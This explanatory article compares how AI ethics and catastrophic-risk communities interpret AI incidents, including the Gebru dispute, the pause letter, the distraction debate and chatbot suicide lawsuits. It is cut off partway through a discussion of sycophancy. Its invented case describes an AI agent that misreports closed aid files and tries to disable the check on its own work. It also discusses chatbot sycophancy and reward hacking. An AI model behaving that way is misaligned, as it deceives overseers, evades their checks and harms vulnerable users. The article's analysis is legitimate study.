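# How the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk communities interpret the same AI incidents

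## The two communities and how to compare their readings of an incident

Two groups of researchers and advocates issue many of the public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). The AI ethics community studies harm that AI systems and the companies behind them are doing now, such as discrimination, surveillance, poor treatment of workers and unaccountable corporate power. The catastrophic-risk community studies how AI could kill very large numbers of people if someone misuses it or humans lose control of it. Since 2020 both groups have written about many of the same events, including deaths linked to chatbots, tests in which AI models chose blackmail, and a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon. They often disagree about what went wrong and who should do what next.

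Both groups have other names, most of them contentious. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) discusses the common ones. "Near term" can suggest that people who work on discrimination are short-sighted, although discrimination will last a long time. If "safety" covers only extinction, it implies that a biased policing tool doesn't affect people's safety. Contrasting "ethics" with "safety" is also odd, since concern for future generations is itself an ethical position.

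### The AI ethics community

The AI ethics community grew out of work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies and their technologies shape each other. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists, dates the community's emergence to the mid-2010s, when research on racial bias in facial recognition and criminal sentencing tools drew wide attention. Researchers who had met at small workshops held their first full conference at New York University in February 2018, according to ACM FAccT. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, in 2019 and took its present name, FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), after the 2020 meeting, according to a historical note to the ACM FAccT (2018) press release. A second conference, AIES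 (AI, Ethics, and Society), covers similar ground.

Two institutes appear often in the ethics community's response to events. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company pushed her out in December 2020. A year later she started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (DAIR, 2021) describes it as a place for research free of large technology companies' influence. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that it began with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, does policy research on commercial surveillance and on the concentration of power in a few companies. It is funded by foundations and takes no money from corporate donors. The Ford Foundation approved a $1,015,000 grant to it in November 2025.

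People in this community look for evidence first in systems already in use and among the people those systems affect. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) names the sociotechnical audit as the typical method, in which the researcher examines a system together with the institution that runs it, looking for bias built into either. The community also treats testimony as evidence. The MacArthur Foundation describes DAIR as a place where researchers work from their own "communities and lived experiences". These methods are good at establishing what happened to whom, but they are less useful for harms that have not yet happened, when there is nobody to interview. According to the summary of AI Now Institute's *The AI Safety Debate Has Lost the Plot* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, points to the established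 field of risk assessment and its standards for claims about the future, and calls claims of extinction unsubstantiated by comparison.

### The catastrophic-risk community

Justen traces the catastrophic-risk community to a mid-1990s mailing list called the Extropians, whose members wanted superhuman AI soon. One of them, the teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote around 1998 that reaching it as fast as possible was his ethical foundation. By 2001 he was working on how to make such a system benevolent, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. His blog grew into LessWrong, an online forum about clear reasoning that became the main place to discuss the danger of advanced AI before most people took the idea seriously. His research group is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

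A second strand came from effective altruism, a movement that began with evidence-based giving to people in extreme poverty. As some of its leading thinkers gave more moral weight to people not yet born, they gave higher priority to preventing extinction, and by 2019 they ranked AI as the gravest extinction threat of the coming century. The movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, is the catastrophic-risk community's second meeting place. The community's researchers also publish at the large machine-learning conferences, and several AI companies have safety teams that publish papers. The Center for AI Safety is one of the community's better-known advocacy and research organizations.

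The early writing was philosophical. Roytburg and Miller credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning it into a research programme of five problems:

- a system may do damage on the way to its goal;
- it may find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking;
- people may be unable to supervise it once its work becomes too complex to check;
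- it may try something dangerous while learning;
- it may fail in situations unlike those it met in training.

Much of the money comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Justen, who discloses that the same funder supports his employer, puts its spending on AI risk since 2016 at more than $530 million. That figure covers about a decade of grants to a whole field, so it isn't directly comparable with the $3.7 million DAIR started with. It does help explain why ethics researchers complain of being outspent, though Bristow and colleagues note that some people on the other side dispute this.

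The central worry, as Kaste (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR, is that a system smarter than people might act quickly to wipe them out, and that the methods behind systems such as ChatGPT have made it harder to work out how to keep an AI's aims in line with human interests. Nobody can observe this danger directly, so researchers rely on argument and on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find out how it fails. They may treat bad behaviour by a present-day model as a warning shot, an event with limited damage that points to a much larger danger. This lets them look for a problem before anyone gets hurt, but its weakness is that the step from the small event to the large danger rests on theory. Critics in AI ethics accuse these researchers of putting probabilities on catastrophes without evidence.

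### Where the division breaks down

Bristow and colleagues call the picture of two opposed camps a false binary, and describe each camp's stereotype mainly to rebut it. They do find real differences, the deepest of which may be about likelihood. People on the catastrophic-risk side generally expect that someone will eventually be able to build agents beyond human control, while people in AI ethics consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. Their values differ too. The catastrophic-risk side tends to count the interests of the greatest number, including future generations, while the AI ethics side gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. But both want regulation, both think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both fear that design mistakes made today will be hard to undo.

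Many people fit neither description. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, argue that AI is a transformative but normal technology, comparable to electricity, and reject both utopian and apocalyptic stories about it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, backed the catastrophic-risk cause in 2023 after long careers in mainstream research. Accelerationists want AI development to go faster and regard both communities as obstacles. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes three camps. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*, a Harvard event, also used a three-way division, and its panel included an AI Now director, a representative of the Center for AI Safety's political arm and an advocate of technological progress.

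The division between the two communities doesn't follow political lines either. When allies of the White House tried in July 2025 to penalise US states for regulating AI, the populist Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Josh Hawley opposed them alongside Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1.

Each community also has internal disagreements, and the clearest example is the one over Anthropic. Seven senior staff left OpenAI to found the company in 2021, reportedly because they did not trust OpenAI's leadership on safety. According to Justen, one wing of the catastrophic-risk community considers Anthropic hypocritical for building what it warns against, while another considers it the one cautious company able to set standards for the rest. Since 2023, people who work on AI safety have also taken up child safety, job losses and the concentration of power,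 which used to be mostly ethics topics.

Still, the division is real. In Roytburg and Miller's study, 83.1 percent of co-author ties stayed within one field. But for any given event, it is safer to sort arguments than people. If a researcher from a safety team writes that a company neglected its teenage users, that argument belongs with the ethics reading, since AI Now could have made it too.

### Five questions for each event

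Communication scholars can compare accounts of the same event by looking at how each one frames it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some parts of a situation and making them more noticeable, which promotes a particular view of it. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and propose a remedy. In Entman's example, American reporters during the Cold War presented a civil war abroad as a problem, named communist rebels as its source, condemned them as atheistic aggressors, and recommended US support for the other side.

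What a writer leaves out can matter as much as what goes in. Entman illustrates this with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. Given a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants saw the same options described in terms of deaths, and only 22 percent chose the certain one, in which 400 people would die.

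Entman's four functions correspond to four questions we can ask about each community's account of an event: what was the problem, what caused it, who deserves blame, and what should people do about it? An author doesn't have to answer all four, but a missing answer is worth recording, because a commentator who names a danger but no culprit makes a different argument from one who names both.

A fifth question, which is not part of Entman's scheme, is what evidence would change the reading. His scheme describes how accounts differ but not how to tell which is nearer the truth. This question separates factual claims, which someone could check, from commitments that no finding would change. Few authors say what would change their minds, so readers usually have to infer it from the argument.

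### Incidents and hazards

The communities often differ before they reach the first question, because they do not agree on which events deserve attention. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy democracies, has drawn up definitions that help here. OECD's *Name it to tame it* sets out the basic pair. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. An AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to such harm. The harm can be of four kinds:

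- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, count psychological harm as harm to health, which includes distress that a chatbot causes. Under their definitions, a death makes an incident "serious", and an AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or a society and may exceed its ability to cope. Near misses count as hazards, and features of a system's design or training can too. Perset and Aranda also allow that many small incidents can add up to a serious one, which fits the ethics community's view that AI does much of its damage gradually.

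An ethics researcher usually starts from an incident, while a catastrophic-risk researcher often starts from a hazard, such as a near miss, a test result, or a small failure that could grow. Much of their disagreement is about what could "plausibly" lead to harm, which the OECD leaves open. Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is almost impossible is unlikely to count a laboratory test as a hazard, but someone who expects it within ten years may consider the same test a serious hazard and more important than a dozen incidents.

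Not everyone defines "incident" as the OECD does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes near misses in its definition, and found no consensus on the term as of July 2025. The OECD's public monitor of incidents and hazards gathers cases from mainstream news coverage (OECD, 2026), so it omits harms that no journalist reports.

### An invented case

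Suppose a city lays off most of its housing clerks and gives their emergency rent aid requests to an AI agent, a system that takes actions through software with little step-by-step direction. The agent closes 400 files as "withdrawn by applicant". Sixty of the families who applied never withdrew, and landlords evict two of them. The agent also tries to switch off a nightly check that compares closed files with the applicants' letters, and fails only because it lacks permission. The lost aid and the evictions are an incident, while the attempt to switch off the check is a hazard.

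| Question | AI ethics reading | Catastrophic-risk reading |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Sixty families lost aid that the city owed them | An agent tried to disable the check on its own work |
| Cause | The city cut its staff and gave applicants no way to appeal | Training rewarded finished tasks, and the agent treated the check as an obstacle |
| Judgement | The city and its supplier wronged people with little power | The developer released a system it could not reliably control |
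| Remedy | Back payments, a right of appeal, an independent audit | Tests for such behaviour before release, tighter permissions, outside monitoring |
| Evidence that would change the reading | Human clerks had wrongly closed just as many files | Engineers trace the attempt to an ordinary software fault |

Both columns are correct, and together they explain more than either does alone. An ethics writer who considers only the sixty families might recommend an audit that depends on the nightly check, which a later version of the agent might manage to switch off. The closures went on for weeks because the families had nobody to phone, and a catastrophic-risk writer who considers only the check would have trouble explaining that. The city wanted a shorter queue and had already removed the people who would have noticed how the agent was shortening it.

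### Limits of the method

Real events are messier than this, and the comparison depends on what people have published. The views of prominent authors are not necessarily those of their community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts because many of the field's opinions "exist only in people's heads" and in lunchtime conversation. Hundreds of approving votes on a forum post show little more than that the idea is popular among that forum's readers. The evidence on the ethics side is similarly skewed towards people who talk to reporters.

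A community's silence is even harder to interpret. Critics who apply Entman's point about omission can read too much into what a community left out, because failing to find commentary is weak evidence that none exists. The commentary may be in a podcast, a paywalled journal or a deleted post. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their own references to protect the individuals involved. An omission is more informative when an author wrote at length about an event but left out one part of it than when a search finds nothing.

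Anthropic is both a party to several of these events and a main source on them. It has commercial reasons to look responsible, and according to Bristow and colleagues, talk of existential risk can benefit AI companies by making their products seem powerful, attracting investment and shaping regulation in their favour. The company also has ties to the community that reads its research most closely. Moskovitz was a major early investor, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, went to work at Anthropic in January 2025. These interests don't make its test results false, and outsiders can often repeat the tests. But its explanation of why a model behaved as it did, or why a negotiation failed, is not reliable enough without independent support.

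## 2020 to 2023: the argument over whether future risks distract from present harms

Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in late 2020 gave AI ethics researchers a strong reason to distrust what companies say about their own technology. When the heads of the largest AI companies began to warn about human extinction in 2023, many of those researchers suspected that the warnings served the companies' interests. Their complaint that talk of future catastrophe takes attention, money or regulation away from present harms became known as the distraction argument.

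### *Stochastic Parrots* and Gebru's departure from Google

The dispute began with a paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021). *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* asked whether language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words, had become too big. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Gebru led Google's Ethical AI team with another co-author, Margaret Mitchell.

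"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) began with the environmental harm of training large language models. It cited an estimate that one training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It argued that people in the Maldives and Sudan would suffer the effects of climate change while companies built the largest models mainly for English. The paper also objected to the training data, because text from the internet over-represents the views of privileged groups and developers were collecting more of it than anyone could document.

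A model that learns from prejudiced text repeats the prejudices in fluent sentences, and readers tend to assume that someone meant them. Bender and colleagues called such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it joins words by probability, "without any reference to meaning". They gave the example of a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" on Facebook. Translation software turned this into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

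"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) urged developers to weigh environmental and financial costs first, and to collect only as much data as they could document. It also warned that time spent getting large models to beat language tests leaves researchers less time for other approaches. This was already an argument about limited attention, although it concerned competing research methods rather than extinction.

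Gebru and Google agree that she left after the company asked her to withdraw the paper, which she and her colleagues had already submitted to a conference (Fortune, 2020). They disagree about most other details. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from each side.

Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, told staff that the team had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. Reviewers then found that it ignored relevant work, including research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, such as naming everyone he had consulted. He wrote that Google accepted her decision to resign.

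Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she started it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months, those staff only asked for updates. Then a manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract the paper. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she could not find out who had written them. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she had replied with six pages of answers and questions, and that an executive responded only by asking her to confirm the retraction.

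Alabama Public Radio reported that Gebru said she would talk to her manager about "a last date" if Google would not explain its process. Google treated this as an offer to resign, which Gebru says she never made. Even in Dean's version, she proposed to work out an end date rather than leave at once, so "forced out" describes the event better than "resigned". Google's motive is less clear. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she didn't think the paper was the only cause.

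By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called the dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". Gebru concluded that technology companies would not regulate themselves. She wanted outside oversight, legal protection for researchers who speak up, and research funding from sources besides corporations and the US military.

### The pause letter and the reply

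In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter now has 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the early signatories, and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

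The first footnote cites *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* to support the claim that AI can pose profound risks to society. Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They agreed with some of the institute's recommendations but said "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. Entman's four questions show where the two documents differ.

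| Question | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Laboratories are building "digital minds" that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control | Companies exploit workers, take data, spread synthetic media and concentrate power |
| Cause | A race between laboratories, with too little planning | The profit motive, and companies' decisions about what to build |
| Judgement | Unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions | The companies that build and deploy the systems are accountable for them |
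| Remedy | A pause of at least six months, by government order if necessary; shared safety rules, audits, liability and watermarking | Laws that make companies disclose training data and label synthetic media; a say for the people most affected |

The two groups' remedies overlapped more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Both wanted synthetic images and text to be watermarked so that people could identify them. Both also wanted outsiders to be able to check what companies do, and neither trusted technology executives to decide alone.

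Gebru and colleagues overstated one charge when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms they listed, which included synthetic media. The institute had asked whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and it proposed watermarking and liability for harm caused by AI. Their criticism was fair on labour and data. The institute asked about job automation but didn't mention the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies or the artists whose work the companies had used.

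In their reply, Gebru and colleagues called powerful digital minds "imaginary" but didn't argue that nobody could build one. Their confidence probably rests on the claim in their 2021 paper that language models handle the form of language but have no access to its meaning. Evidence against that claim would weaken their dismissal of future risk, but not their points about workers, data or corporate power.

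The Future of Life Institute was more open about its central assumption. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote that they expected AI to match the best humans at almost any task, but acknowledged that "perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this". They didn't say what would change their minds. They also listed discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and environmental damage as serious concerns, and said that working on these did not rule out working on future systems.

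Mitchell was not convinced, and told Reuters that the letter promoted priorities that benefited the institute's supporters. She said that ignoring harm happening now was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The institute's answer does not refute her point about priorities, because an organisation can care about two problems and still use its best chance at public attention for only one.

The two accounts of the AI race also explain more together than either does alone. The institute suggested that companies might welcome a pause but feared falling behind if they stopped alone, which explains why a responsible company might continue. Gebru and colleagues pointed to profit, which explains why the companies were racing and why asking them to stop voluntarily was unlikely to be enough.

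### The extinction statement of May 2023

Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

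The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help. The LessWrong announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the hope that the statement would make extinction a respectable subject for public debate.

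Measured against Entman's questions, the sentence identifies a problem and barely outlines a remedy, but it gives no cause and assigns no blame. That made it easy to sign for people who disagreed about almost everything else, including executives whose companies were building the systems in question. This also gave critics good reason to be suspicious, since an executive could sign without promising to change anything. The press release added that it was crucial to address the harm people were already experiencing, but the signed sentence doesn't mention that harm.

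Ethics researchers could also compare this welcome with what had happened to Gebru at Google, which had executives among the signatories. Bristow and colleagues record the complaint that companies had punished employees for raising present harms and then invested in work on existential risk, or at least claimed to support it.

### The distraction argument, step by step

The worry that discussing future AI risks distracts from present harms dates to at least 2016, according to *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence might draw attention away from pressing issues. A *Nature* editorial brought the worry to a much larger audience in June 2023 by urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday.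 It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a paper about public debate on extreme risks.

Most versions appeared in interviews and opinion pieces, which rarely spell out each step. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the argument as follows:

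1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation; it lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks; and it leads politicians to concentrate their legislation on possible future systems.
2. If the talk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harm AI causes today.
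3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from addressing that harm.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the alarm. They add that technology executives have always influenced policy, with or without talk of extinction.

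Some of the evidence is weaker. The paper cites a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety concerns to regulators. It takes this to suggest that OpenAI wants less discussion of every kind of harm, and so is unlikely to be promoting talk of extinction as a diversion. But a company could easily silence employees with specific complaints while its chief executive speaks in general terms about the distant future. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious stake in the answer.

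The second premise is true only if extinction risk takes up a limited resource that would otherwise have gone to present harms. Critics have had at least three different resources in mind, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

Public attention is one resource that future risks could draw away from present harms. Newspaper space and readers' patience are limited, so a week of headlines about extinction could push out a story about a biased hiring tool. But it could instead push out a story unrelated to AI, and the distraction argument requires that coverage of present AI harms be what is lost.

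The argument also concerns money and the people it pays for. Bristow and colleagues report complaints that the catastrophic-risk community has been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. The funding gap is large, but it doesn't show that one side took money from the other. Coefficient Giving's main donor might never have paid for research on algorithmic discrimination, and DAIR got its first grants from other foundations. Swoboda and colleagues point out that funding for AI ethics organisations continued as concern about extinction grew. This is evidence against a collapse in funding, but it doesn't show how much the organisations would have received without that concern.

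The argument is most plausible when applied to regulators' time, because legislatures and ministers can deal with only so many issues. Bristow and colleagues describe how a company might gain by calling for rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding rules on the ones it already sells. In 2026 some critics went further, claiming that companies promote fears of extinction to escape liability. The British government featured existential risk prominently at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on local air pollution. But companies also sell biased systems across borders, so this only partly explains the summit's focus.

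American policy offers better evidence against the argument. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. These decisions show that politicians didn't stop addressing present harms, though it is unclear what else legislators might have passed with the time they spent on the bill Newsom vetoed.

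Swoboda and colleagues also make the opposite case, that concern about one risk can increase concern about others. Someone who starts to worry about extinction has to consider how it might happen, and may come to see weak oversight or careless companies as part of the problem. A law passed to address one risk can also help with another, since an independent audit could look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities. They accept that trade-offs exist. A regulator worried about bias might want developers to clean up their training data, which a regulator worried about extinction might consider a waste of effort.

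### Bender's objection to the word "schism"

By mid-2023 journalists and researchers were describing the dispute as a split within one field. Bender rejected this description in a July 2023 post, *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*. The separate origins of the two communities support her on this point, because a schism divides people who once belonged together.

Her objection went beyond history. Bristow and colleagues cite the post for the charges that the catastrophic-risk community's concerns are rooted in eugenics, that they contain nothing of value, and that elites worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to reach them. The word "schism" therefore matters in practice, because people who believe there is one will probably want a reconciliation, while someone who thinks one side has nothing to offer has no reason to seek it.

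Bristow and colleagues also report that some researchers, both inside and outside the catastrophic-risk community, object that this kind of criticism conflates distinct ideas. Preventing a catastrophe could be worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe, and the history of an idea can't settle whether a future system will escape human control. The two literatures also overlapped somewhat. The footnote in the pause letter that cites *Stochastic Parrots* also lists a 2022 paper from AIES, one of the ethics community's conferences, about how current AI might add to existential risk.

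### An experimental test

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether discussion of future risks distracts the public from present harms. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part twice, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

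One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction argument is right about public concern, people who read about extinction should give lower ratings to immediate harms. The table shows the estimated effect of the extinction headlines. The adjusted P value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05 before treating an effect as more than chance.

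| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
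| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, though the evidence for this was weaker on the ten-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment they increased it slightly, which fits the idea that worrying about one risk makes people worry more about others, but the increase was not statistically significant in the third experiment.

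One result does favour the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was larger and asked each participant about every type of outcome. The earlier result was therefore more likely due to chance, although the third experiment does not show that there is no effect.

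In the third experiment, which measured all three ratings, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of both about equally. Extinction headlines were therefore competing with people's firm existing concern about immediate harms. These results are compatible with the conclusion of Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) that messages centred on extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

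A participant in an AI safety course reported a similar result on the EA Forum, from a much smaller survey of 82 students. Those who first thought about AI safety were no less concerned about bias and somewhat more supportive of policies against it. The survey adds little to the Zurich experiments because it included so few students and found no matching effect when the order was reversed.

Reading five headlines is weaker exposure than months of news coverage. The rating scales also let participants worry about every risk at once, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than Hoes did when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

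The experiments count against the claim about public concern but don't test the claims about funding and lawmaking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, draws the same distinction. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test the funding claim, researchers could compare individual foundations' grants before and after 2023 to see whether money moved from work on present harms to work on extinction risk. To test the lawmaking claim, they would need committee agendas and records of stalled bills, since they can't tell from the laws that passed what was crowded out.

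## 2024 to 2026: deaths and delusions linked to chatbots

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company behind a chatbot that her son had talked to for months before he died by suicide. Dozens of similar lawsuits followed. AI ethics writers blame companies for designing chatbots that win people's affection and for releasing them too early. Catastrophic-risk writers focus more on the fact that the chatbots behaved in ways their developers didn't want, and they expect the same flaw to do far more damage in more powerful systems. Both explanations involve sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when that harms them.

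Most public information about the conversations comes from the plaintiffs' legal complaints. The plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and the companies dispute much of what the lawyers infer from them.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to chatbots that play invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that one of the chatbots told him to "come home" after he expressed suicidal thoughts and never directed him to a helpline (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on chatbot technology at Google before starting Character.AI, and Google later rehired them (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen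 suicides*).

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let most of the case continue, including the wrongful death claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Futurism quotes her remark that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". This matters because the US Constitution protects speech from many kinds of lawsuit. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so Conway made no finding about what caused Setzer's death.

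In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the filings contained no admission of liability. A settlement would avoid a trial and leave the question of cause unanswered.

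### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine began talking to ChatGPT in September 2024, at first about homework, and died by suicide the following April, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with their son for months, helped him write a note and discouraged him from confiding in them. In their complaint, they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and blame the human-like manner and sycophancy of GPT-4o, the model he used.

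The Raines also argue that OpenAI could have intervened. Arshad reported that OpenAI's systems classified 377 messages as self-harm content, but according to the complaint, nothing ended the conversation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) adds the allegation that OpenAI already blocked users who asked for copyrighted material and chose not to do the same when they talked about self-harm. If so, part of the failure was OpenAI's decision about how to respond to a warning it already had.

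On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post about users in crisis. The company acknowledged that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", but it did not admit that this had happened in Raine's case. In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death, arguing that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help and blaming his "unforeseeable" misuse of the product. By then, however, safety researchers had spent two years publishing work on how training can make a chatbot behave this way.

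### The GPT-4o update and the mechanics of sycophancy

After a model has learned to predict text, people compare pairs of its answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a second system that predicts which answers people will like, and then adjusts the chatbot to score well on it. The ratings measure whether an answer pleased someone, not whether it did them any good.

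In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, found that all five AI assistants they tested were sycophantic. In the human ratings used for training, agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people would choose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

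Even a mild preference for flattery in people's ratings can make a chatbot much more flattering. Suppose people choose the flattering answer six times out of ten, which gives odds of 1.5 to 1. In the standard formula for this kind of training, the chatbot's odds of flattering someone are multiplied by 1.5 raised to a power that depends on how hard the developer trains on the ratings. With a power of ten, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a chatbot that used to flatter in 10% of its answers would now do it in more than 86%. The calculation is simplified, since developers combine several reward signals and some of them discourage flattery.

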